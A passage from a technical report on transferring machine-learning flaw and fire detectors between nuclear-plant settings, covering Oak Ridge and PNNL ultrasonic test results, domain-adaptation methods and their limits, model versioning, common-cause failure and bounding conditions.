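If the beam travels at 50 degrees but the software assumes 45, the software places a reflector 50 millimetres along the beam at a depth of 35.4 millimetres instead of 32.1. In a pipe wall 32 millimetres thick, the base of a crack would then appear about 3 millimetres beyond the far side. An analyst who knows the joint may recognise the mistake. A network trained only on cracks that start at the far side of the wall has no basis for recognising it, and cropping the image there would remove the echo before the network received it.

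Human analysts also struggle with some materials. PNNL's *Evaluation of Commercial Advanced NDE* (2025) tested modern probes without machine learning and found that detection rates dropped as the grain structure grew more complex and were lowest where cast steel met cast steel. PNNL also lists dissimilar-metal welds as currently difficult to examine, along with "far-side" examinations, in which the sound has to cross the weld before it reaches the flaw. Some apparent failures of transfer may therefore occur because no sound from the crack gets back to the probe, which retraining the model can't fix.

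### Saw cuts in place of cracks

Pipes that cracked in service are scarce and often radioactive, so researchers make artificial flaws. The cheapest is a slot, cut with a saw or eroded with electric sparks (an "EDM notch"). Its faces are flat and separated by air, so it reflects nearly all the sound that reaches it. In a real crack, the faces may touch and let some of the sound through, and their roughness scatters the rest. Real cracks can also branch. Thermal fatigue cracks, which laboratories grow by repeatedly heating and cooling the metal, are a better imitation.

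Conventional inspection methods that worked on simple test specimens did poorly on more realistic ones. In the late 1970s Westinghouse, which built many of the reactors with cast piping, ran a trial in which inspectors found every flaw deeper than 20 percent of the wall and raised no false calls. The specimens had mechanical fatigue cracks, which are comparatively open and flat, only one type of grain structure, and none of the edges and corners that confuse inspectors in a plant. In 1981 and 1982 six commercial teams tried specimens with thermal fatigue cracks, varied grains and realistic weld shapes, and none detected flaws reliably. When Westinghouse and PNNL then compared specimens, inspectors using conventional methods found 2 of 29 thermal fatigue cracks. The NRC report attributes the surprisingly good early result to the type of crack and the absence of edges and corners.

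A network trained on saw cuts could repeat that mistake by learning to associate flaws with bright, clean echoes. Developers who train on simulated echoes take a similar risk. The Oak Ridge team ran an experiment to test whether this happens.

### Six specimens at Oak Ridge

Sun and colleagues used four stainless-steel specimens. Two were welded plates, 73 and 29 millimetres thick, each with four saw cuts about 100 millimetres long and 30 percent of the wall thickness deep. The third was a large pipe with four saw cuts and three thermal fatigue cracks. The fourth, called the valve pipe here, was a section of pipe joined to a cast stainless valve, with three thermal fatigue cracks. They also used two specimens with dissimilar-metal welds (DMW). One was a pipe with four thermal fatigue cracks, and the other was a nozzle joined to cast stainless pipe, with two thermal fatigue cracks and two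 EDM notches.

The network was trained on one or two specimens and tested on others, to keep it from recognising a specimen instead of a flaw. All the results below come from a 45-degree probe that sends shear waves, in which the metal moves at right angles to the beam. The percentages are of B-scan images.

| Training data | Test data | Flaw images detected | Sound images called flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
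| Thick plate | Thin plate | 83% | 5% |
| Thick plate | Large pipe | 89% | 14% |
| Thick plate | Valve pipe | 31% | 8% |
| Both plates | Large pipe | 94% | 19% |
| Both plates | Valve pipe | 95% | 50% |
| Valve pipe | Thick plate | 88% | 67% |
| Valve pipe | Thin plate | 100% | 99% |
| Valve pipe | Large pipe | 0% | 0% |
| Large pipe, cracks only | Thick plate | 2% | 0% |
| Large pipe, cracks only | Thin plate | 20% | 0% |
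| Large pipe, cracks only | Valve pipe | 0% | 0% |
| Large pipe, cracks only | Large pipe, saw cuts | 92% | 11% |
| Valve pipe, then large-pipe saw cuts | Thick plate | 89% | 9% |
| Valve pipe, then large-pipe saw cuts | Thin plate | 83% | 22% |
| Thick plate | DMW pipe | 7% | 2% |
| Thick plate | DMW nozzle | 2% | 0% |
| Large pipe, all flaws | DMW pipe | 39% | 2% |
| Large pipe, all flaws | DMW nozzle | 0% | 0% |
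| DMW pipe | Thick plate | 22% | 2% |
| DMW pipe | Large pipe | 4% | 0% |
| DMW nozzle | Thick plate | 3% | 39% |
| DMW nozzle | Large pipe | 10% | 10% |

The thick-plate network's training data contained only saw cuts, yet it detected each thermal fatigue crack in the large pipe in 83 to 100 percent of the images. It did about as well on the saw cuts in the same pipe, detecting them in 72 to 100 percent. The saw cuts were therefore adequate stand-ins for the cracks here, even though the network was tested on a pipe with a wall half as thick as the plate.

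Training on thermal fatigue cracks gave poor results, but there were too few crack images for a fair comparison with other flaws. The cracks in the large pipe supplied only 80 flaw images, compared with 406 from the thick plate and 138 from the valve pipe. The team also reserved whole flaws for validation, so a network trained on three cracks can have learned from two at most. Sun and colleagues say they can't tell whether the cracks differ between specimens or the network memorised its few examples. The network trained on the large pipe's cracks detected 92 percent of the saw-cut images from the same pipe but at most 20 percent from any other specimen, so changing the specimen did far more harm than changing the type of flaw. *Classification of Ultrasonic B-Scan Images from Welding Defects* (Sun, Jacob and Ramuhalli, 2024) reports the same pattern from four stainless-steel specimens with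 the same two kinds of flaw, but it appears to be part of the same body of work and hardly counts as independent confirmation.

The thin plate gives the clearest evidence on how a flaw's position affects detection, because its four saw cuts are almost identical in size. The network detected three of the cuts in 91 to 94 percent of their images. It detected the fourth, which lies inside the weld and gave a weaker echo, in only 54 percent.

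In the valve pipe, the cracks lay on the far side of the weld from the probe. Sun and colleagues attribute the poor score of 31 percent to this position and the small size of the flaws. Size can't be the main reason, because the network did worst on the largest crack, which was 70 millimetres long and went through two-thirds of the wall. It flagged only 16 percent of that crack's images, perhaps a dozen, and made some 28 false calls elsewhere on the specimen, so an analyst would have had little reason to examine the dozen more closely. The cast valve may also have contributed, but the effect of cast grains can't be separated from that of the weld with only one specimen.

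Adding the thin plate to the training data raised detection on the valve pipe from 31 to 95 percent, but it also raised false calls from 8 to 50 percent. Sun and colleagues do not count this as a substantial improvement, because the network now flagged half the sound metal as flawed. The added images showed more saw cuts of similar size and position.

The networks failed whenever they were moved between stainless-steel and dissimilar-metal welds (DMWs), in either direction. The network trained on the thick plate scored 85 percent overall on the DMW pipe but detected only 7 percent of the flaw images. The overall score hid this failure because 712 of the 804 images showed sound metal, so a program that always answered "non-flaw" would have scored 89 percent. The joints also differed in shape and thickness, so the experiment can't show how much of the loss is due to the metal. None of the training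 specimens was an ordinary carbon-steel weld, so the experiment didn't test the move from steam line to cooling pipe.

The effects of the probe and its settings are easier to isolate, since the team could scan the same flaws again. The network trained on the thick plate with shear waves detected 35 percent of the flaw images when a longitudinal-wave probe scanned that same plate, and none on the other three stainless specimens. Changing only the beam angle was as harmful. After training at 45 degrees, the network detected nothing at 60 or 70. After training at 60 degrees, it detected 99 percent of the flaw images at 45 but also misclassified 84 percent of the flaw-free images as flawed. The one combination that worked was training at 70 degrees and testing at 45, with 80 percent of the flaw images detected and 4 percent false calls. Sun and colleagues could not explain why it worked.

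Software settings matter as much as hardware. When the team left out the gain adjustment for the test images only, detection on the thin plate fell from 83 to 28 percent. When they left out the cropping instead, it fell to zero. On the large pipe, omitting the gain adjustment slightly improved detection. A contractor who uses the same probe but another version of the preparation software could therefore break a working detector without changing the network. If the detector then raised no alarms, the result would look the same as one from a sound weld.

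The network trained on the valve pipe had classified nearly everything in the plates as flawed. Further training on the saw cuts from the large pipe partly corrected this. The network then detected the thin plate's flaws about as well as the one trained on the thick plate had, but with more false calls.

### How far the results reach

The Oak Ridge percentages are based on far fewer flaws than images. A 100-millimetre saw cut produces about 100 nearly identical slices, so the 406 flaw images from one plate show only four flaws. The whole study had 26 flaws. Detecting all four flaws in the plate would still be compatible with a true miss rate of just over 50 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence. There is even less evidence for claims about materials, because those depend on the number of specimens. The study had two specimens with dissimilar-metal welds and two with cast stainless parts,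 and the nozzle is counted in both pairs.

Chance in training adds to the uncertainty. Sun and colleagues point out that repeating the training does not normally produce an identical network. Later results from Oak Ridge give some idea of the spread. *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis* (Elen, Prowant and colleagues, 2025) reports that a network trained on the thick plate detected none of 128 flaw images from the valve pipe, where the earlier network had detected 31 percent. The paper also compares two kinds of supervised network, both trained on the thick plate and tested on the large pipe. These detected 97 and 99 percent of the flaw images, but one made no false calls and the other called 56 percent of the unflawed images flawed. Part of the apparent effect of the material is therefore due to the particular network.

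The small sample weakens the evidence from the successful tests more than the evidence from the failed ones. If the detector finds nothing on one plate after a 15-degree change of angle, that is enough to disprove the claim that it works at any angle. The good result on the large pipe supports reusing the detector on similar pipes with the same probe and settings, but even there, a useful estimate of the miss rate would require tests on more pipes. Sun and colleagues also ask for confirmation with additional data.

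### A commercial detector on dissimilar-metal welds

Laboratory networks trained on four flaws are a poor guide to what a company with a large collection can build. PNNL has tested a commercial system, TrueFlaw's Box. Elen and colleagues gave it scans of dissimilar-metal mock-ups, mostly pipe-to-nozzle joints 12 to 14 inches across, with thermal fatigue cracks and a few EDM notches. They tested a model for dissimilar-metal welds that TrueFlaw had supplied in April 2025. PNNL recorded its scans using the same procedure as for TrueFlaw's training data. The material, probe and method were therefore close to those the model was built for, so the test is closer to a best case than to a test of transfer.

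An expert inspector compared each indication with the known flaws. The model often marked one crack several times, so the team counted one mark as a detection and rejected the duplicates. The model detected 92.5 percent of the flaws, with 95 percent bounds of 81 and 99 percent. It missed three, which implies that it found 37 of 40. Elen and colleagues put the false-call probability at 44 percent. Precision, the share of counted indications that were real flaws, was also 44 percent, which implies about 47 false calls in addition to the 37 detections.

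A newer model found every flaw but raised more false calls. According to the slides, PNNL received it in June 2025, but Elen's poster in *Evaluation of Automated Data Analysis Systems for In-Service Inspections* compares the April model with one from July and reports the same change. Both may refer to the same update. It is hard to call the result progress without the number of extra false calls, because lowering the April model's alarm threshold would also have found more flaws and raised more false calls. With only 40 flaws, the drop from three misses to none could be due to chance, and finding all 40 is still compatible with a true miss rate of about 7 percent.

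The newer model could well be the better assistant for an analyst who reviews every indication anyway, because a false call takes a few minutes to check and a missed crack may do much more harm. If the model decided alone, more than one false call for every real flaw would send crews to examine a lot of sound metal, and the warning about ignored fire alarms would also apply.

PNNL excluded its scans of cast stainless steel from the results because no applicable procedure existed, so the evaluation has no score for the material that disturbs the sound most. The agenda of a January 2026 NRC meeting lists new talks by PNNL on commercial analysis software and by Oak Ridge on machine learning. PNNL had already planned to retrain models for dissimilar-metal welds to find out whether each site needs its own model.

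## Adapting the model to its new setting, and what can go wrong

When a model performs badly in its target setting, developers usually adapt it rather than start again, using data from the new setting to change the model or its inputs. Their options depend on what data they have. A camera in the cable room records thousands of frames an hour, but hardly any will show a fire. Flaw detectors have the same problem, because most welds are sound. Several methods therefore adapt the model without labelled examples from the target setting. These methods can work, but developers need labelled examples from that setting to check whether they have.

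### Fine-tuning on labelled examples

Fine-tuning continues training an already trained model on labelled target examples, usually in smaller steps so that the parameters don't move far. Developers often freeze the early layers of the network, which respond to simple patterns such as edges, and let only the later layers change. The fine-tuned network has the same design but different parameters. The Oak Ridge team used fine-tuning to partly correct the network that had flagged nearly every image of the thin plate.

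With few examples, the network may memorise them. One remedy is to keep the source data in the training mix. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, analysed models that minimise a weighted sum of the two training errors:

$$\alpha\,\hat\varepsilon_T(h) + (1-\alpha)\,\hat\varepsilon_S(h)$$

Here $h$ is a candidate model, $\hat\varepsilon_T$ and $\hat\varepsilon_S$ are its error rates on the target and source examples, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 (source data only) to 1 (target data only). The best $\alpha$ depends on how much the settings differ and on how many examples come from each. In a sentiment-classification experiment, intermediate values of $\alpha$ worked better than using either set alone or weighting every example equally.

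Fine-tuning can also destroy abilities that the model had before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a simple fire model gives one point for flame-coloured pixels and one for smoke, and sounds an alarm at one point or more. Its developers fine-tune it on footage from a cable room, where orange lamps put flame-coloured pixels in every frame and the only "fires" are staged smoke tests. Training reduces the points for colour to zero, because this removes all the false alarms and the model still detects every staged fire. The model now misses an open flame that gives off little smoke. Testing it on more footage of the same kind would not reveal the loss, because that footage contains no open flames either. Mixing old fire images into the training data helps prevent the loss, and testing the adapted model on every kind of fire that the old one could detect helps reveal it.

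Large pretrained vision models can avoid part of this problem. In their 2026 experiments, Liang and Osorio Rivera kept DINOv2 frozen, so training on the new products could not damage its general visual features. The detector still did worse when the lighting varied, though apparently by less than an older one. That comparison covered only lighting, not a new camera position or a different kind of fault.

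### Giving the old examples new weights

Importance weighting uses labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs. Developers estimate how much more common each kind of input is in the target setting, then retrain the model with each source example weighted accordingly. If the correct answer for a given input is the same in both settings, as under covariate shift, then

$$R_T(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_S}\big[w(x)\,L(f(x),y)\big], \qquad w(x) = \frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}$$

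so the weighted loss on source data equals the target risk. No target labels appear anywhere in the formula.

The equation holds only if the source data include every kind of input that occurs in the target setting, because weighting cannot replace missing images. If an input common in the target setting is rare in the source data, weighting leaves few images to train on. Suppose 1 percent of Idaho's 9,898 training images had orange lighting and every frame in the cable room does. The orange images would each get a weight of 100 and all the others a weight of zero, leaving about 99 images to train on. Weighting also does not fix concept shift. A welding arc labelled "no alarm" in the workshop keeps that label at any weight.

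For prevalence shift, developers weight the examples by class instead, which requires the share of target inputs that show a fire. They can estimate this share without labels if the miss rate $m$ and the false-call rate $a$ have stayed the same. When the model raises an alarm on a share $A$ of the target frames,

$$\pi_T = \frac{A - a}{1 - m - a}$$

This works reasonably well when fires or flaws are common, but it fails in the cable room. Idaho's false-call rate comes from 45 false alarms in about 1,237 images, so its standard error is about half a percentage point. An error of that size in $a$ shifts the estimate of $\pi_T$ by slightly more than half a percentage point, over fifty times the assumed share of one fire frame in 10,000.

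### Aligning features without target labels

The inner layers of a network turn an image or an echo into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layers compute the answer from them. Feature alignment trains the inner layers to produce similarly distributed features in the source and target settings while keeping the network accurate on the source examples. It needs labelled source data and unlabelled target data.

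*Label Alignment Regularization for Distribution Shift* (2022) lists the common ways to do this. Some methods shrink a statistical distance between the two sets of features, such as the difference between their covariance matrices, which describe how the features vary together. Adversarial methods train a second network to identify which setting a feature list came from, and train the first network to make that impossible.

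Alignment worked well on a pair of carbon-fibre aircraft panels. Gardner, Fuentes and colleagues (2020), in *Machine learning at the interface of structural health monitoring and non-destructive evaluation*, scanned both with ultrasound. The source panel contained thin plastic sheets, inserted during manufacture to imitate places where the layers had separated. The target panel had real damage of that kind, was slightly thicker and had a different fibre lay-up. The team reduced the 300 numbers describing each echo to ten, chosen to bring the average source and target features close together. They then gave each point on the target panel the label of the nearest labelled point from the source panel.

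Without alignment, the classifier labelled 91.7 percent of the target points correctly, worse than the 95.2 percent achieved by calling every point undamaged. With alignment, it labelled 99.0 percent correctly. The team also used a score that weights the damaged and undamaged classes equally and falls with both misses and false alarms. Alignment raised this score from 0.737 to 0.943, and calling every point undamaged would score 0.487. Much of the improvement came from removing false alarms. The test covered almost 220,000 points, but they all came from one panel with two main areas of damage, so together they are evidence of roughly one successful transfer.

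### A bound on the target error

Ben-David and colleagues also proved a limit on how badly a model can do after a move:

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) + \lambda$$

The target error is at most the source error, plus half the divergence $d$ between the settings, plus the combined error of the best single model for both. The full version of the bound adds a term for the uncertainty from estimating $d$ with a finite sample.

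The divergence $d$ runs from 0 to 2 and measures how easily a classifier of a suitable type can tell source inputs from target inputs. To estimate it, developers mix unlabelled inputs from both settings and train a classifier to sort them. If the best classifier wrongly sorts a share $e_S$ of the source inputs and $e_T$ of the target inputs, then

$$d = 2\,(1 - e_S - e_T)$$

A classifier that wrongly sorts 10 percent of each gives $d = 1.6$. The bound then allows a target error 80 percentage points above the source error, even before adding $\lambda$. In Zech's X-ray study, where a network could identify the hospital almost perfectly, half the divergence would be close to 1 and the bound would be uninformative. The pneumonia networks performed worse at new hospitals, but still far better than chance. A large divergence therefore doesn't prove that a model will fail, because it also includes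 differences that have no effect on the answer. Alignment is meant to remove such differences from the features and so make $d$ small.

The last term is

$$\lambda = \min_{h}\,\big[\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_T(h)\big]$$

where the minimum runs over all the models that the developers are considering. It is large when no single model can handle both settings, for example because the same echo means a crack in carbon steel and grain noise in stainless. Calculating it requires $\varepsilon_T(h)$, the share of target inputs that a model gets wrong, and nobody can count wrong answers without knowing the right ones. More unlabelled scans give a better estimate of $d$ and no information about $\lambda$.

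*Representation Bayesian Risk Decompositions and Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2020) gives an example with points on a plane that also works for echoes. Suppose that in carbon steel the flaw echoes are loud and early and the harmless ones quiet and late, while in stainless steel the flaw echoes are loud and late and the harmless ones quiet and early. Half the echoes in each steel come from flaws. A network that keeps only loudness and one that keeps only timing both have perfectly aligned features and make no errors on carbon steel. On stainless steel, however, the loudness network is always right and the timing network is always wrong.

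Engineers cannot tell the two networks apart using unlabelled stainless data, however much they collect, but they could with a handful of labelled flaws. The example also shows that alignment can make the last term worse. At the start, a model based on loudness would work well for both steels, but that model is no longer available once the network has discarded loudness. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) compares domain adaptation to causal inference because success in either often depends entirely on assumptions about quantities that nobody can observe. Such assumptions are a weak basis for a safety claim.

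### When flaws are rarer in the new setting

Alignment has a further problem when the frequency of flaws differs between the settings, as it almost always will between a training collection and a working plant. For example, suppose half of 1,000 source images show flaws, but only a tenth of 1,000 target images do. If alignment gives both sets the same distribution of features and the model makes no errors on the source images, it will flag 500 source images and therefore also 500 target images. At most 100 of those target images can show flaws, so at least 400 are false calls and the target error is at least 40 percent.

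Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a general result of this kind:

$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(d_{JS}(Y_S,Y_T) - d_{JS}(Z_S,Z_T)\Big)^2$$

Here $d_{JS}$ is a distance between distributions that runs from 0 to 1, $Y_S$ and $Y_T$ are the correct answers in each setting, and $Z_S$ and $Z_T$ are the features. The result applies when the answers differ between the settings at least as much as the features do. Better alignment reduces the distance between the features, which raises the minimum combined error. If training also drives the source error towards zero, the remaining error must fall on the target. For the example above, the theorem gives a minimum error of about 7 percent, much less than the 40 percent found by counting. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound isn't always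 the tightest.

*A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018) reports an experiment in which an adversarial method was trained to transfer digit recognition from one image collection to another where the digits occur with different frequencies. Accuracy on the target digits rose quickly, in fewer than ten rounds, then slowly declined while accuracy on the source digits kept improving. The decline was more pronounced when the frequencies differed more. Stopping near the peak would have kept the benefit, but finding the peak requires labelled target digits.

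*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls methods that combine alignment with low source error "fundamentally flawed" when class frequencies differ. This criticism is fair for perfect alignment, though the early rise in the digit experiments suggests that partial alignment can still help. Developers can also weight the source classes to match the target before aligning. In the example, making flaws count for a tenth of the source data would remove the conflict. But developers would have to know that the target share is a tenth, and according to the survey, determining when class frequencies can be matched without target labels is an open problem.

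This difficulty largely did not arise with the aircraft panels, because about 5 percent of the points showed damage in both the classifier's training data and the target test data. Gardner and colleagues had picked out informative parts of the source panel for training, so the match depended partly on their choice. An inspector with a new panel would not know what share of damaged points to aim for. In the cable room, by contrast, perfect alignment with Idaho's training collection, in which half the images show fire, would make the camera raise an alarm on about half of all frames.

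### Recalculating statistics and adapting during use

Many networks contain normalisation layers, which put each feature on a common scale:

$$z = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

During training, the computer estimates the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each feature, and the network uses these stored values after training. A low-effort way to adapt the network is to recalculate $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from unlabelled target data and leave every other parameter unchanged.

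Suppose one feature measures haze. In the training data, half the frames are quiet and score about 0, and half show fire and score about 4. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 2, so quiet frames get $z=-1$, fires get $z=1$, and the alarm sounds above zero. In the cable room, poor light adds 3 to every score, so quiet frames get $z=0.5$ and constantly set off the alarm. If the developers recalculate the mean from a quiet week, it becomes 3 and quiet frames get $z=0$, which is the alarm threshold. Small fluctuations then push about half of them over it. Recalculating the mean removed the effect of the light, but it also recreated the frequency problem within a single layer of the network, because half the training frames showed fire and none of the frames from the quiet week did.

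Updating the statistics continuously is riskier. A smouldering fire raises the haze score to 7 and keeps it there. If the system recalculates its mean from the last ten minutes, the mean also climbs to 7, and the smoke-filled frames get $z=0$, the same value as an empty aisle. The slow fires expected in the cable room are the most likely to be missed this way. Other methods adjust the model's parameters during use to make its answers more confident, which can reinforce a wrong answer. It is safer to recalculate the statistics once, using footage a person has checked, then freeze the model and set a new threshold on labelled examples.

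### Training on altered and simulated examples

Developers can also try to make the training data resemble the target setting through augmentation, which means altering source images while keeping their labels. For the cable room, they might tint workshop images orange, darken them, add speckle and shrink the flames. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) describes augmentation as a way to cover scenarios that are too costly, slow or dangerous to record. A real fire beside safety cables is one such scenario. Augmentation covers only the changes that developers think of, and it can make labels false. If a flame is shrunk until it disappears but the image is still labelled "fire", training on that image teaches the network to associate the background with fire.

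Simulation instead creates the examples from a physical model. In *Application of machine learning to ultrasonic nondestructive evaluation*, Pyle (2023) trained a network to estimate the depth of cracks in oil pipelines from ultrasonic images. The training set held 14,343 simulated sets of images, and the test used 756 sets measured on 15 physical defects that were not used in training. A network trained only on simulation had a typical error of 0.64 millimetres on the measured data, about 7.5 times its error on simulated data. One cause was a simplification in the physics that breaks down for defects longer than 4 millimetres and makes the echo from the tip too strong. The network estimated the depth of a real 5-millimetre crack as 4.4 millimetres. Underestimating depth is more dangerous than overestimating it, because a cracked pipeline may then stay in service too long.

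Pyle tried three ways of adding a few measured defects:

- Weighted mixing combined both kinds of data and gave them equal total influence, which amounts to setting $\alpha$ to one half. With a single measured defect, which supplied 54 sets of images, each measured set counted about 266 times as much as a simulated one.
- The pairing method matched simulated images with measured ones and trained the network so that the distance between their features reflected the difference in crack depth.
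- The adversarial method first trained the sizing network on simulation alone. It then trained a second network to sort pairs of images by whether they had the same depth and whether they came from the same source. Finally it retrained the sizing network so that the second network could still compare depths but could no longer tell simulated images from measured ones.

With four measured defects, pairing reduced the spread of the errors by 13 percent and the adversarial method by 17 percent, from 0.63 to about 0.52 millimetres. That is a useful gain for four specimens, but it closes only about a fifth of the gap between simulated and measured performance. Weighted mixing needed at least five defects to beat training on simulated or measured data alone. Training on measured data alone needed at least 13 defects to beat training on simulated data alone.

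The choice of defects also mattered. Both leading methods did best when the four defects were evenly spread over the range of lengths and angles. Pyle also tried eight random choices, and the one with the most tightly bunched defects gave no improvement over simulation. For the other random choices, the errors did not closely follow the spread of the defects. Still, a company that can afford only four specimens would do well to start with the extremes of size and angle.

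### A pump model moved between plants

With one measured defect, Pyle's pairing method did slightly worse than simulation alone. Two other published methods did so badly in early tests that Pyle dropped them. Pyle attributes their poor results to their being optimised for a mixture of labelled and unlabelled target data, whereas all the pipeline data had labels.

Negative transfer in the strict sense is a different failure, in which knowledge from the source setting makes the model perform worse in the target setting than it would without that knowledge. To detect it, developers have to train a comparison model on target data alone. They can't detect it by comparing the adapted model with the unadapted one, because both contain the source knowledge.

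Manjunatha, Agarwal and Palas (2022) provide part of this comparison in *Federated-Transfer Learning for Scalable Condition-based Monitoring of Nuclear Power Plant Components*. They trained models on data from six pairs of cooling-water pumps at a two-reactor plant, merged them into a master model, and moved it to a single-reactor plant. The pumps have no safety function. The models classified hourly measurements as healthy or unhealthy. At the second plant, "unhealthy" meant that debris was blocking the water's path through the condenser. They used two kinds of model, a neural network and a support vector machine (SVM), an older method that separates classes with a boundary placed as far as possible from the nearest examples.

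| Method at the second plant | Accuracy, pump A | Accuracy, pump C |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "healthy" | 66% | 72% |
| SVM trained only at the second plant | 66% | 93% |
| Transferred SVM, no retraining | 81% | 80% |
| Transferred neural network, no retraining | 80% | 77% |
| Transferred neural network, retrained | 94% | 97% |

On pump A, the transferred SVM easily beat the locally trained one, which did no better than always predicting "healthy". On pump C, which had about three times as much data, the local SVM beat the transferred one by 13 percentage points, so using the same source model there unchanged would have been negative transfer. The similarity of the machines was therefore a poor guide to whether transfer would help.

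Retraining gave the best scores, but it is hard to say how much the first plant's data contributed to them. Manjunatha and colleagues retrained the neural network on 80 percent of the second plant's data but did not train one on that data alone, which might have been enough. Neighbouring hours also resemble each other, so if the team split the data at random, the test set contained near-copies of the training hours. When they retrained the SVM with 20 percent of the data, the score for pump C rose above 95 percent, but the score for pump A did not improve.

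### A retrained model is a new design

Fine-tuning a neural network is a design change even if the code stays the same, because the parameters determine the network's behaviour as rules do in conventional software. Recalculating the normalisation statistics is also a design change, because the same image can then produce a different output.

The change isn't fully predictable either. Pyle trained each network 20 times from different random starting points, and the results varied even with the same data and settings. An updated model can also do better on average but miss flaws that the old one found. Suppose the old version of a flaw detector missed three flaws out of 40 and the new one misses two. If the old version found those two, the update has added two new misses despite the better score. Developers should keep the old version and compare the two versions flaw by flaw.

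Ashmore and colleagues divide a model's life into data management, model learning, model verification and deployment. They place transfer learning, in which developers start from an existing model, in the learning stage. An adapted model therefore goes through verification like any other, on data produced independently of the training data. If it fails, developers collect more data or train it further.

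Once the developers have adapted the model, they freeze it and give it a new version number. That version has to cover the parameters, the preparation software, the alarm threshold and a record of the training data. The software is included because the Oak Ridge tests showed that changing it can break a detector even when the parameters stay the same. The developers then test this version on enough labelled target cases to support the claimed miss rate. The plant may also need a regulator's approval before using it.

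Test cases must not come from the data used for adaptation. Pyle therefore kept all measurements of a given physical defect together, in either the adaptation data or the test data. This makes testing harder when flaws are scarce, because each cracked specimen used for fine-tuning leaves one fewer for the test.

Ashmore and colleagues note that developers can install a new model during maintenance or update the existing one while the system is running. Updating a running system undermines the test, because the model in use may soon differ from the one that passed. For a safety function, it is better to collect data during use, adapt a copy of the model offline, and replace the working version only after the copy has passed its own test.

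### Shared data and shared faults

Plants often protect against a failure by using two systems of different design, so that one fault is unlikely to disable both. When a single cause does disable both, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Al Rashdan and colleagues warn that computer-vision models are vulnerable to this because their developers often use the same open datasets. Even if two companies write separate software and choose different networks, both models can miss a kind of fire that the shared dataset lacks.

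Suppose a plant installs fire detectors from two companies, and each detector misses 50 fires in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both detectors miss the same fire only 2.5 times in 1,000 on average. But suppose both detectors miss the same 20 smouldering cable fires, because the public dataset on which both companies trained contains no fires of that type. The pair then misses at least 20 fires in 1,000, at least eight times as many as the plant calculated by assuming independence.

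Overlap in training data can be hard to trace. Idaho's 2019 and 2021 fire detectors may both have been trained on YouTube material, so a plant that paired them could not assume they had learned from different fires.

Pretrained networks can create the same dependence even when the companies collect all their own images. If both build on a frozen copy of DINOv2 whose features barely change when thin smoke is present, the layers added on top have little information for detecting it in either product. Label errors in shared data can also affect both products, and so can a bad adaptation if both companies use the same unlabelled footage from the plant. Training the same network twice from different starting weights gives two models that make somewhat different mistakes, but both still have the same gaps in their training data.

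Before treating two models as independent, plant staff need to know which datasets, pretrained networks and adaptation data went into each. They should also test both models on the same fires from the new setting and count how often both miss the same one. This takes many fires because joint misses should be rare. Replacing one of the cameras with a heat sensor that uses a fixed temperature limit removes the shared training data, though both devices may still be slow to detect a fire behind a closed cabinet door.

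## Setting the bounding conditions and detecting when they are exceeded

Once developers have frozen an adapted model, somebody has to write down where a plant may use it. The result is a set of bounding conditions, the limits on inputs, equipment and surroundings within which the evidence for the model should hold. "Suitable for cable rooms" is too vague, because nobody could check on a given afternoon whether the room still qualifies. "At least 50 lux at floor level and no more than 5 metres from the camera" is better, because a technician can measure both. (Lux measures how much light falls on a surface. A well-lit office has about 500.)

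### Listing the parameters and finding the gaps

Engineers start by listing the influential parameters, which are the properties of the component, flaw, equipment or surroundings that can change the model's result. For the flaw detector, many of these come from the Oak Ridge experiments: the metal, the wall thickness, the size of the flaw and its position relative to the weld, the probe's wave type and angle, and the software's gain and cropping settings.

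Each parameter gets a range or, for parameters such as camera model and software version, a list of permitted values. The first draft of these limits should describe the target setting, even where the data don't cover it. Engineers who start from the data tend to set the limits around the footage they have, which can leave out conditions that will occur, such as dim light in the cable room when a lamp fails.

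The developers then record separately which values of each parameter occur in the training data and in the test data. Training on dim footage may improve the model in dim light, but only tests in dim light can show whether it has. If the model passes enough tests in conditions that its training data lacked, those results are also evidence that it works in those conditions. Both records should count distinct fires or flaws instead of images.

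Old collections often lack the necessary measurements. Most of the images that Griffel and colleagues used came from Flickr, and photographs of fires rarely come with a light-meter reading or the distance to the flames. Developers can measure a picture's brightness, but cameras adjust their exposure, so a dim room and a bright one can produce similar pictures. The correct entry for lighting is therefore "unknown", which counts as a gap.

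For each gap, the engineers can collect data, restrict the use or reject the reuse. Collecting data makes sense if the condition is common and they can stage it safely. Restricting the use works if the plant can control the condition, for example by adding a lamp. If the model must work in a condition that the plant can neither control nor test, the engineers should reject the reuse, at least for that part of the job.

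### Why separate ranges don't cover combinations

Suppose the workshop tests include fires up to 12 metres away in bright light, and the cable-room tests include fires up to 4 metres away in dim light. The combined data contain no fire in dim light more than 4 metres away, even though they cover both light levels and every distance up to 12 metres when light and distance are checked separately. Such fires are probably the hardest to detect, because the flame fills very few pixels and the camera adds speckle in low light.

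The number of combinations grows quickly. Six parameters at four levels each give

$$4^6 = 4{,}096$$

combinations, or cells. Just four well-chosen recordings can include every level of every parameter, yet they fill only 0.1 percent of the cells.

A more demanding plan would cover every pair of levels, such as dim light with a distant flame. Six parameters form 15 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of levels, for a total of 240. Each recording covers 15 of these, so at least 16 recordings are needed, and careful planning can get close to that minimum. But about 20 recordings would still leave more than 99 percent of the cells empty, and they could miss a failure that occurs only when dim light, a distant flame and haze coincide.

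Testing all 4,096 cells with staged fires is impractical. The easiest way to reduce the number is to hold some conditions constant. If the plant installs permanent lamps with a backup supply and permits only one camera model, two of the six parameters are fixed and 256 cells remain. Engineers can also exclude combinations that cannot occur. They then have to choose which of the remaining cells to test and argue that the results carry over to the others.

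### Influential parameters in ENIQ's guidance

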